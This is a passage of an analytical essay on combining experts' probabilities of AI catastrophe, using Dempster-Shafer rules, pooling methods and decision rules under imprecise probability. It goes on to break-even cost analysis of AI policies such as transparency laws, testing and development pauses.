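The two readings differ when somebody combines several sources. Walley treats belief functions as a special kind of lower probability, but notes that theories of uncertainty differ greatly in their rules for combining them. The usual rule for combining belief functions is Dempster's, which is easiest to understand with unreliable witnesses. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. Only one of the witnesses can be right.

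| Who is reliable | Mass | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Only Mrs Peacock | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.60 assigned to impossible combinations and divides the other masses by 0.40 so that they sum to 1. This gives a belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did. The remaining 0.125 represents ignorance.

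For two triplets, the conflict is K = c₁n₂ + n₁c₂, and Dempster's rule gives

c = (c₁c₂ + c₁i₂ + i₁c₂) / (1 − K)

i = i₁i₂ / (1 − K)

with n calculated in the same way as c. Yager's rule uses the same products but does not divide by 1 − K. It adds K to the ignorance instead, so that disagreement makes the group less sure.

### Two more questions for experts

Lohn proposes that people keep asking experts for a probability of catastrophe, but also ask two more questions. These are how certain the experts are that it will occur and how certain they are that it will not, or how strong the evidence is for and against it. The two answers give c and n, and the remainder is ignorance.

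The extra questions can distinguish opinions that would otherwise be reported as the same probability. Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet as c/(c + n), so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. The first expert has strong evidence against catastrophe and gives it a Plausibility of 0.25, while the second has almost no evidence either way and gives it a Plausibility of 0.997.

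Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose concerned and sceptical groups began at 25% and 0.1%. The sceptics might have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this was the real situation, because the groups' arguments suggest different Beliefs. The concerned group cited the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

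The example also depends heavily on the formula c/(c + n), which lets a tiny amount of evidence determine the probability. Converting a triplet into a probability requires a choice about how to treat the ignorance. If we instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the same triplets give probabilities of about 0.25 for the sceptics and 0.50 for the concerned group, and the 250-fold difference shrinks to twofold.

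Lohn then combines the judgments of two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

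If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The experts' evidence doesn't conflict, so the combined Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so Plausibility is 1.

If each expert's remaining mass counts as evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The mass on which both experts agree is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by the 0.71 that is not in conflict, which gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule leaves Belief at 0.03 and counts the conflict as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 0.32.

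Lohn warns against always reading the combined numbers as bounds on a probability. In the second row of results, for example, two experts give D probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, so their hull is 0.15 to 0.20, but the combined number is 0.042, well below that range. The rule adds the experts' evidence together, so its result can be more extreme than either expert's opinion.

The first row shows someone who knows nothing. Their triplet, [0, 0, 1], gives a Plausibility of 1 to catastrophe and also to no catastrophe. A high Plausibility by itself is therefore no more a reason to halt AI development than to continue it, although Lohn thinks that large Plausibilities may motivate more aggressive policy.

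### Experts who have read the same papers

Dempster's rule assumes that each source contributes separate evidence, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers and test the same models. Suppose ten of them read one article, and each reports being 20% certain of catastrophe. Dempster's rule would count that article ten times. The combined Belief would be 0.89 if the other 80% is ignorance, or about one in a million if it is evidence against catastrophe.

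Even when the experts' evidence is independent, the rule needs a suitable starting probability. When the experts report no ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds. Lohn notes that the 0.042 agrees with a Bayesian calculation, but this is true only if both experts started at 0.5 before seeing their evidence. In that case, both found evidence against catastrophe, so together they should be more doubtful than either alone. If they started at 0.1, both found evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 0.28.

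Because of this hidden starting point, an expert who studies AI risk for years and concludes that the probability is exactly one half is treated as if she knew nothing. Combining her [0.5, 0.5, 0] with a colleague's [0.2, 0.8, 0] returns the colleague's triplet unchanged. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that the problem is fundamental because two of the theory's claims lead to an inconsistency: that probability functions are special cases of Belief functions, and that Dempster's rule can combine Belief functions based on distinct evidence.

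Dempster's rule gives worse results when applied to probability ranges. As triplets, A, B and C's ranges are [0.001, 0.99, 0.009], [0.02, 0.90, 0.08] and [0.10, 0.60, 0.30]. The rule combines them into a Belief of 0.0002 and a Plausibility of 0.0005, a range below the lowest number anyone on the panel gave.

*Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains the mistake. If two sources each put bounds on the same unknown probability, that shared probability links them, so they do not count as distinct evidence. The correct way to combine their bounds is to take the intersection. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) gives a similar example in which two sources roughly agree on how biased a coin is, but combining them with Dempster's rule implies a much stronger bias than either suggested. The paper rejects the rule altogether,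 partly because ordinary probability theory has no standard rule of this kind and doesn't need one.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives the same patient a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) calculates the conflict between them as 0.9999 and their only agreement, on a tumour, as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

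The same thing can happen with AI risk. If one expert gives "no catastrophe" 99% and misuse 1%, and another gives loss of control 99% and misuse 1%, the combined result is that misuse is certain to cause a catastrophe. Yager's rule instead gives misuse a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which is at least a fair description of two experts who disagree almost completely.

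Defenders answer that the example breaks the rule's assumptions. If both doctors were perfectly reliable, the first would have ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, and a tumour would be the only diagnosis left. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) makes the more general point that the rule removes contradictions and gives strange results when the experts are not fully reliable.

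R. Haenni published a reply along these lines in 2005. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, follows Haenni in reworking the case. It assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right, and finds a Plausibility of 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for a tumour. That is a much better diagnosis, but *DSmT* objects that Haenni has solved a modified problem. In the original problem, the conclusion would be the same even if each doctor had given a tumour only one chance in a million.

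Dempster's rule can be unsafe even when the conflict is low. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) shows this with another pair of doctors, whose combined opinion is exactly the first doctor's however much they conflict. For instance, suppose the first doctor puts 0.9 on flu and 0.1 on "flu or a cold", and the second puts 0.3 on "flu or a cold", 0.1 on concussion and 0.6 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule removes the concussion because it contradicts the first doctor, and nothing else in the second opinion narrows down the first. A panel could therefore lose an expert's only distinctive claim without a high conflict score to signal the problem.

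### Discounting unreliable experts

The usual repair is to reduce each expert's mass before combining. If an analyst thinks an expert is reliable to degree r, the triplet becomes

[rc, rn, 1 − r + ri].

Lohn's analyst gives both experts a reliability of 30%. Discounting changes the masses for the expert at 20%, who reports no ignorance, from [0.20, 0.80, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.70]. The other expert's masses become [0.045, 0.255, 0.70]. For a single expert, this is the same arithmetic as a contamination class with ε = 0.7. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's rule gives 0.076 and 0.59. The choice of rule hardly matters here because discounting has reduced the conflict between the experts from 0.29 to 0.026.

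It has also made the result depend on the analyst. Here is what Dempster's rule gives for A, B and C's ranges if the analyst assigns all three the same reliability.

| Reliability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.43 |

Plausibility rises by a factor of more than 900 from the top row to the bottom, although the experts' judgments are the same in every row. A court can sometimes estimate a witness's reliability from past testimony, and Lohn suggests that reliability may be easier to judge than the truth of what a witness claims. This seems doubtful for forecasts of catastrophe. The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, for example, gave an analyst little guidance on whose long-run estimates to discount. Discounting also doesn't fix the independence problem, because the rule still counts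 every copy of the shared evidence, even though each copy has less weight.

### Pooling experts who share evidence

When experts interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends applying the geometric pool, which the brief calls logarithmic pooling, to the entries of their triplets. With equal weights, the two discounted experts give [0.052, 0.248, 0.70]. The pooled Belief lies between theirs rather than above both, which is desirable when the second expert brings no new evidence.

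However, the method breaks down when a triplet contains a zero. Suppose the expert at 15% treats the remainder as ignorance, [0.15, 0, 0.85], and the expert at 20% treats it as evidence against catastrophe, [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The geometric means for "no catastrophe" and ignorance are both zero, so after rescaling the pool is [1, 0, 0]. Neither expert assigned catastrophe more than 20%, but the pool assigns it 100%, a result as bad as Zadeh's. This requires only that the experts interpret the remainder in the two ways Lohn describes.

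Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because it has external Bayesianity, which the brief describes as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. The standard condition, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana state it, is instead that the order of pooling and updating on shared evidence does not matter. Logarithmic pooling does not have the property Lohn describes if one combines experts two at a time with equal weights, because the last expert added gets half the weight. With the original credences of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.25, pooling A with B and then adding C gives 0.047, while pooling B with C and then adding A gives 0.011.

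The brief's comparison of two orders for combining three experts doesn't distinguish arithmetic from geometric averaging either. The first order averages the first two experts' assessments, then averages the result with the third's. The second averages each of the first two assessments with the third, then averages the two results. With equal weights at every step, both orders give the third expert half the weight and the others a quarter each, whichever average is used. The comparison matches the standard condition only if the third expert's assessment is treated as new evidence that multiplies the others' odds.

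The geometric pool meets the standard condition for ordinary probabilities, but it does not always meet it for triplets with ignorance. Suppose two experts with triplets [0.4, 0.4, 0.2] and [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] both learn of a study whose triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. Belief in catastrophe is 0.85 if each expert combines the study with their own opinion by Dempster's rule before the analyst pools the results, but 0.81 if the analyst pools the experts' opinions first and then adds the study.

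## Choosing an action with a set of probabilities

Someone with a single probability function can calculate the expected loss of every option and choose the one with the smallest. With a set of functions, the expected losses depend on which function is used, and so may the ranking of the options. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation, and these rules can lead to different policies from the same expert opinions.

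### Four rules and one table

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a government has three options. It can do nothing, require a safeguard that costs 1 unit and halves the risk, or pause AI development, which costs 8 units and cuts the risk by 80%. If the probability of catastrophe without any action is p, the expected losses are 100p, 1 + 50p and 8 + 20p.

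| Option | A (p = 0.001) | B (p = 0.05) | C (p = 0.25) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| Safeguard | 1.05 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| Pause | 8.02 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 7.92 |

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss under A, requiring the safeguard under B, and pausing under C. The safeguard also has the lowest expected loss under the linear pool, the geometric pool and the median. An option's regret under a probability function is its expected loss minus that of the best option under the same function. Under A, for example, pausing has an expected loss of 8.02 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1, so the regret of pausing is 7.92.

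Let L(X, P) be the expected loss of option X under a function P in the set.

| Rule | When it permits option X | Permitted here |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | No option has a smaller worst case, where the worst case is the largest L(X, P) over the set | Pause |
| Minimax regret | No option has a smaller largest regret over the set | Safeguard |
| E-admissibility | There is some P such that, for every alternative Y, L(X, P) ≤ L(Y, P) | All three |
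| Maximality | For every alternative Y, there is some P such that L(X, P) ≤ L(Y, P) | All three |

The regret rule comes from Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, and the other definitions follow Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. (Γ is a traditional symbol for the set of probability functions.)

Γ-maximin selects the pause because its highest expected loss is 13.0, compared with 13.5 for the safeguard. Minimax regret selects the safeguard, whose expected loss is never more than 0.95 above that of the best option. E-admissibility and maximality rule out no options, since each has the lowest expected loss under some expert's probability. All these results also hold for the convex hull of the experts' probabilities.

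Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility under every probability function in a closed convex set, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the set has only one member, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

### An option that is nobody's favourite

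Another option is a weak safeguard that adds a fixed loss of 0.7 units and cuts the risk by a quarter. Its expected loss is 0.7 + 75p, or 0.775 for A, 4.45 for B and 19.45 for C. It is better than doing nothing only if p is above 0.028, and better than the full safeguard only if p is below 0.012. No p meets both conditions, so the weak safeguard is never the best option, even for a compromise in the hull, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because A prefers it to the full safeguard and B prefers it to both doing nothing and the pause.

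Bradley thinks such cases count against E-admissibility. The rule permits the weak safeguard when the only alternative is doing nothing, and also when the only alternative is the full safeguard, but forbids it when both alternatives are available. Bradley finds it reasonable that an option acceptable against each alternative separately should stay acceptable when all of them are available.

In this example, though, excluding the weak safeguard seems right, because the government has a better way to hedge. If it tossed a coin to decide between doing nothing and the full safeguard, its expected loss would be 0.5 + 75p, which is 0.2 less than the weak safeguard's for every p. A regulator could get much the same effect by requiring the full safeguard at a random half of many similar projects. When random mixtures are available, maximality also rejects the weak safeguard, and the two rules then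 agree on the hull in all cases, not just this one.

### When the experts agree about what to do

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss what economists call the ex ante Pareto condition, which requires a group to prefer X to Y if every expert in it does. If the experts share the same values, the linear pool meets this condition, because averaging their probabilities also averages their expected losses.

The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that weighted averaging is the only rule returning a single probability function that always preserves the preferences the experts share. The geometric pool fails for the two experts who both gave D a probability of 0.10 but disagreed about its likely cause, because it gives D a probability of 0.0625. Suppose a ban caused a loss of 8 units and removed the whole risk. Both experts would prefer it to doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 10 units by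 their own probabilities. Under the geometric pool, the expected loss from doing nothing is only 6.25 units, so doing nothing would be better than the ban.

A set of probabilities preserves unanimous preferences under all four rules. If every expert prefers X to Y, X has a lower expected loss than Y under every probability function in the hull, so maximality and E-admissibility reject Y. Γ-maximin also rejects Y, because Y's expected loss is larger than X's even under the function that is worst for X, which gives Y the worse worst case. The same argument works for regret.

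The guarantee no longer holds if the experts' values differ as well as their probabilities. Jasper and Kamal both wanted to see the film *Ocean*, but averaging their probabilities reversed that preference. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that the result depends on how the two describe the choice. If they treat "going to the cinema" as a single outcome, both value it at 1 and the group goes, but the group stays at home if they distinguish a documentary from a heist film before pooling. The philosopher Matthias Hild showed that a group's preference can keep reversing as the description becomes more detailed.

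Something similar could happen in a dispute about AI policy. Suppose two officials must choose between doing nothing and the pause. One thinks a catastrophe is fairly probable but counts only the people alive today. The other thinks it is improbable but also counts future generations, and so judges that it would be much worse.

| | Probability | Cost of catastrophe | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from pausing |
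|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 0.20 | 40 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Second official | 0.01 | 600 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Average of both | 0.105 | 320 | 33.6 | 14.7 |

Each official alone would do nothing, but they would pause if they averaged their probabilities and values. Mongin showed that when values differ, no rule that returns a single probability function can always respect unanimous preferences. Using a set of probabilities does not help if one official's probability is combined with the other's values. For example, with a probability of 0.20 and a loss of 600 units, the expected loss is 120 units from doing nothing and 32 from pausing.

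Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, when two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, the only way to respect the preferences they share is to keep each person's probabilities paired with that person's own values. A published range for P(doom) contains no such pairs. This matters less when a minister asks experts only for probabilities and applies the government's values to each expert's answer. The minister may then reject a policy that every expert favours, but that can be reasonable if the experts' values differ from the public's.

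### Letting one expert decide

Critics of Γ-maximin usually object that it gives the worst case all the influence. In the table, every option's expected loss rises with p, so the choice depends only on C's credence. The rule would still choose the pause if 99 other experts agreed with B. But if C's credence fell from 0.25 to 0.23, the rule would switch to the safeguard, whose worst expected loss would be 12.5, compared with 12.6 for the pause.

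Bradley gives a more extreme example, in which you know nothing about a coin's bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a tiny sum for certain, say a penny, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about 1.1 pence. Γ-maximin requires choosing the second, because the first would be worth nothing if the coin always landed tails.

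Γ-maximin can choose an option that is not the best under any probability in the set. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and one of six options pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Γ-maximin picks that option, although for every chance of heads in the range some other option has a higher expected payoff.

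Γ-maximin does explain why many people would rather bet on red than on black with Ellsberg's urn, since the chance of black could be zero. Under minimax regret, the two bets are equally good. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) apply a version of Γ-maximin to the predictions of machine-learning models, and report that it reliably avoids catastrophic decisions while reducing average performance only slightly. But they first use an α-cut to drop predictions that fit the training data poorly. A panel on AI risk has no comparable data with which to drop estimates, so its worst case may come from a member who is exaggerating.

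Minimax regret uses both ends of the range, so it is less one-sided, although it too would switch to the pause if C's credence rose above about 0.50. Its main weakness is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the government can choose only between the weak safeguard and the pause. Their largest regrets are 6.45 and 7.25, so the rule selects the weak safeguard. Somebody then proposes a ban that costs 12 units and removes the risk. The largest regrets become 7.45 for the weak safeguard, 7.25 for the pause and 11.23 for the ban, so the rule now selects the pause. A campaigner could therefore get a pause by proposing a ban that has no chance of being adopted.

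### Rules that leave the choice open

E-admissibility and maximality avoid these problems by ruling out fewer options. They permit all three of the original options, A, B and C, and would still do so if the range of credences were wider. They also permit Bradley's bet on ten heads in a row, which looks like a bad choice to almost anyone.

Levi responded by adding a second step, which uses Γ-maximin to choose among the E-admissible options. Here that leads back to the pause. Bradley shows that the combined rule's choice can also change when an option is added that nobody chooses. Suppose you are again dealing with the coin of unknown bias, and can have either £10 if it lands heads or £3 for certain. Both options are E-admissible, and the second step selects the £3. If you are also offered a bet that wins £8 on tails and loses £1 on heads, then for any bias, one of the two bets is better than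 £3, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible. The second step then selects the £10 bet, which it previously rejected.

Bradley concludes that an option is irrational if it is worse than some alternative according to every probability in the set, but that no one has found a satisfactory rule for narrowing the options further. A government can still choose when several policies pass this test, but the experts' probabilities don't settle the matter, so ministers have to decide how cautious to be. They could use Γ-maximin or minimax regret, as long as they present the rule as a policy of caution and not as something the experts recommended.

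### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities is acceptable. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion about H does not change between them. You might reasonably take just one bet if you were confident about H. But Elga argues that refusing both is irrational, because accepting both would leave you $5 better off whether or not H is true.

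A person with a single probability for H never refuses both bets, since the first is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and the second is favourable if it is above 0.4. Now suppose your probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality permit you to refuse each bet when you consider it separately, so you may refuse both and end up with nothing.

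Chandler objects that this calculation ignores the foreseeable effect of the first choice on the second. But Chandler also proves that, with this corrected, the permissive rules can still allow an agent to refuse both bets, even if the agent is certain of choosing rationally later and of remembering the first choice.

Γ-maximin does better if you look ahead. Once you have accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with a worst-case expected value of −$5, so you will accept. If you refuse the first bet, you will also refuse the second, because its worst-case expected value is −$7.50. At the start you are therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept the first bet. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against Γ-maximin, and objects instead that the rule can lead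 you to pay to avoid information.

Minimax regret also takes at least one of the bets. For a single bet, it amounts to using the midpoint of your range, here 0.45. Elga objects to any such midpoint rule. The rule values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, but if your evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify that price. This objection is strong against someone who claims that the evidence alone fixes the price, but weaker against a government that openly adopts minimax regret as a convention.

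### Plans, sequences and permitted choices

Elga considers three other ways a defender of imprecise probabilities could rule out refusing both bets. In one, acting narrows your opinion, so if you refuse the first bet, your range for H shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and you will want the second. Elga replies that putting on a raincoat would then require you to become more confident of rain, although you have learned nothing about the weather. This reply seems decisive, and it would be just as odd for C to become less worried about AI because a government had decided against a pause.

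Another proposal is that if you refuse the first bet, you should plan to accept the second and then do so. A third is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice is rational. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. If Sally has refused the first bet, the second offers her the same gains and losses as it would if nobody had offered the first. The same choices about the second bet should therefore be rational for her in both situations.

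In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and object that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods can be incomparable. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law may switch between them and end up worse off than if they had stuck to either. That is a reason to choose carefully, but it does not prove that the person has an exact ranking.

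Planning seems the best of the replies, provided that it is not presented as a new law of rationality. Sally can compare whole plans before the first offer. Every function in her set values accepting both bets at $5 more than refusing both, so maximality and E-admissibility both exclude the plan of refusing both. If she plans to refuse the first bet and accept the second, accepting the second will still be permissible given her opinion when it is offered, so keeping to the plan never requires her to do something she thinks is a mistake. Elga is right that the permissive rules do not force her to keep to the plan. But she has a good practical reason to do so, since anyone who decides on each bet separately may refuse both and forgo the $5.

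Governments face the same problem. Suppose 2 of the pause's 8 units of loss occur at the start and cannot be recovered. A government may begin the pause by acting on C's view, then act on A's view and cancel the pause before it has any effect. Its expected loss is then 2 + 100p, which every expert on the panel would consider 2 units worse than doing nothing. E-admissibility permits both choices, even though no new evidence arrived between them. The government could avoid this waste by comparing complete plans before it starts and changing course only in response to new evidence.

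## Which AI policies are justified across the whole range

A government can justify some measures without knowing which expert's P(doom) is right, because those measures cost so little that even a very small chance of catastrophe makes them worthwhile.

### The break-even test

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and an expert gives it a probability of p if the government does nothing new. The expected loss is pL. With a measure that costs c and removes a share r of the risk, the expected loss is c + p(1 − r)L. The measure pays off if c is less than prL, which means

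p > c/(rL).

The right-hand side is the measure's break-even probability. Every expert should prefer the measure to doing nothing if this value is below the panel's lower probability, and none should if it is above the upper probability. If it falls between the two, some experts should prefer the measure and others should not.

With L = 100, a reporting rule that costs 0.005 and removes 10% of the risk breaks even at a probability of 0.005/(0.1 × 100) = 0.0005, half of A's credence of 0.001. The safeguard and the pause from the earlier example break even at higher probabilities.

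| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Experts who prefer it to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 0.005 | 10% | 0.0005 | A, B and C |
| Safeguard | 1 | 50% | 0.02 | B and C |
| Pause | 8 | 80% | 0.10 | C |

The test only compares having a measure with not having it, so a measure that passes may not be the best option. A measure's benefit also depends on which others are in place. If the safeguard is already in place and the reporting rule removes 10% of the remaining risk, the rule's break-even probability doubles to 0.001, and A no longer gains from it.

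A measure may have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. If these are worth b, the break-even probability falls to (c − b)/(rL), and a measure with b greater than c is worth having even at p = 0. This matters for large panels such as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Some of them answered 0%, so their lower probability is zero, and only measures with b greater than c are justified across the whole range.

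### How much a given risk is worth spending on

To apply the test to real policies, we need L in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

This analysis counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a democracy can't use the better-known argument from the value of future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

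Jones models a country deciding how much of its income to spend on reducing a single extinction risk at the end of a roughly ten-year period. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level averages above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

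The model therefore has a break-even point too. With the baseline values in Jones's equation, the first dollar is worth spending only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 0.24%. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would spend nothing on such a programme, while someone who put it at 5% would spend about a third of GDP. The break-even point also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which can change it by a factor of more than 40 even if everyone's estimate of the danger stays the same. If spending a year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk, the break-even point falls to about 0.04%, and if it would remove only 10%, the break-even point rises to about 1.6%.

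These thresholds apply to a broad spending programme, not to every measure, because a cheap rule can remove far more risk per dollar than the programme does on average.

### Reporting, testing and blocking

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, are transparency laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supported them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes the approach behind them, in which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He explains that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have imposed pointless burdens and missed the real dangers. Transparency would supply the evidence for better-targeted laws later. The break-even formula leaves out the benefit of gathering this evidence, which a sceptic and a pessimist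 can both value.

Even without it, such laws are easily justified if they reduce the risk even slightly. Using the $10 million figure, A would pay $100 per person (0.001 × 1% × $10 million) to remove 1% of the risk, or about $34 billion for the whole United States. The laws apply to few companies and surely cost much less than that.

Outside testing and whistleblower protection are probably similar, as long as a bad test result has no automatic consequence. The drawbacks change once a government can act on the result. In the same essay, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block the release of a dangerous model.

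*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

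The speed limit would require companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that delayed every US company equally would leave their relative positions unchanged, so the same delay could set each company back much less than if it acted alone.

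### What delays have to achieve

Nobody seems to know what these delays would cost society, so we use a rough assumption. If AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth and the economy never makes up for a delay, a one-year delay costs each American about $850 a year, or $25,500 over 30 years. We count each wait once and assume that it holds up all of AI's benefits for its full length, which probably overstates its cost. For the reporting rule, we assume a cost of $340 million, or $1 per American. The table gives the share of the risk that each measure would have to remove to satisfy A, B and C.

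| Measure | Assumed cost per American | A (0.001) | B (0.05) | C (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $1 | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.00004% |
| One-year delay, only if a model fails a test (1% chance) | $255 | 2.6% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 14-day wait | $980 | 9.8% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 75-day wait | $5,240 | 52% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| One-year pause | $25,500 | Impossible | 5.1% | 1.0% |

Even conclusive evidence that a pause works would not persuade A, because A would not pay $25,500 even to remove the whole risk. But A might accept a rule that imposes the same delay only after a failed test. A expects almost every failure to be a false alarm, so the cost to A depends on how often the test wrongly fails a safe model. If false alarms are rare, a power to block models that fail the test can appeal to people who would never agree to a general pause.

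The figures depend heavily on the growth assumption. If AI adds five percentage points to annual growth, a one-year pause would have to remove about a quarter of the risk to satisfy B. The figures also leave out lives that AI might save. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. Counting foreigners' lives or future generations among those at risk would instead make a pause easier to justify.

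Harms much smaller than extinction can also justify blocking powers. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Someone who gives D a probability of zero might still see an even chance of an AI accident that costs $100 billion. That is an expected loss of $50 billion, so reducing it by 1% is worth $500 million. Whether everyone supports the measure then depends on the probability of such accidents, not on P(doom).

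### Doubts about the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these probabilities at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a trusted model, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is to use personal judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

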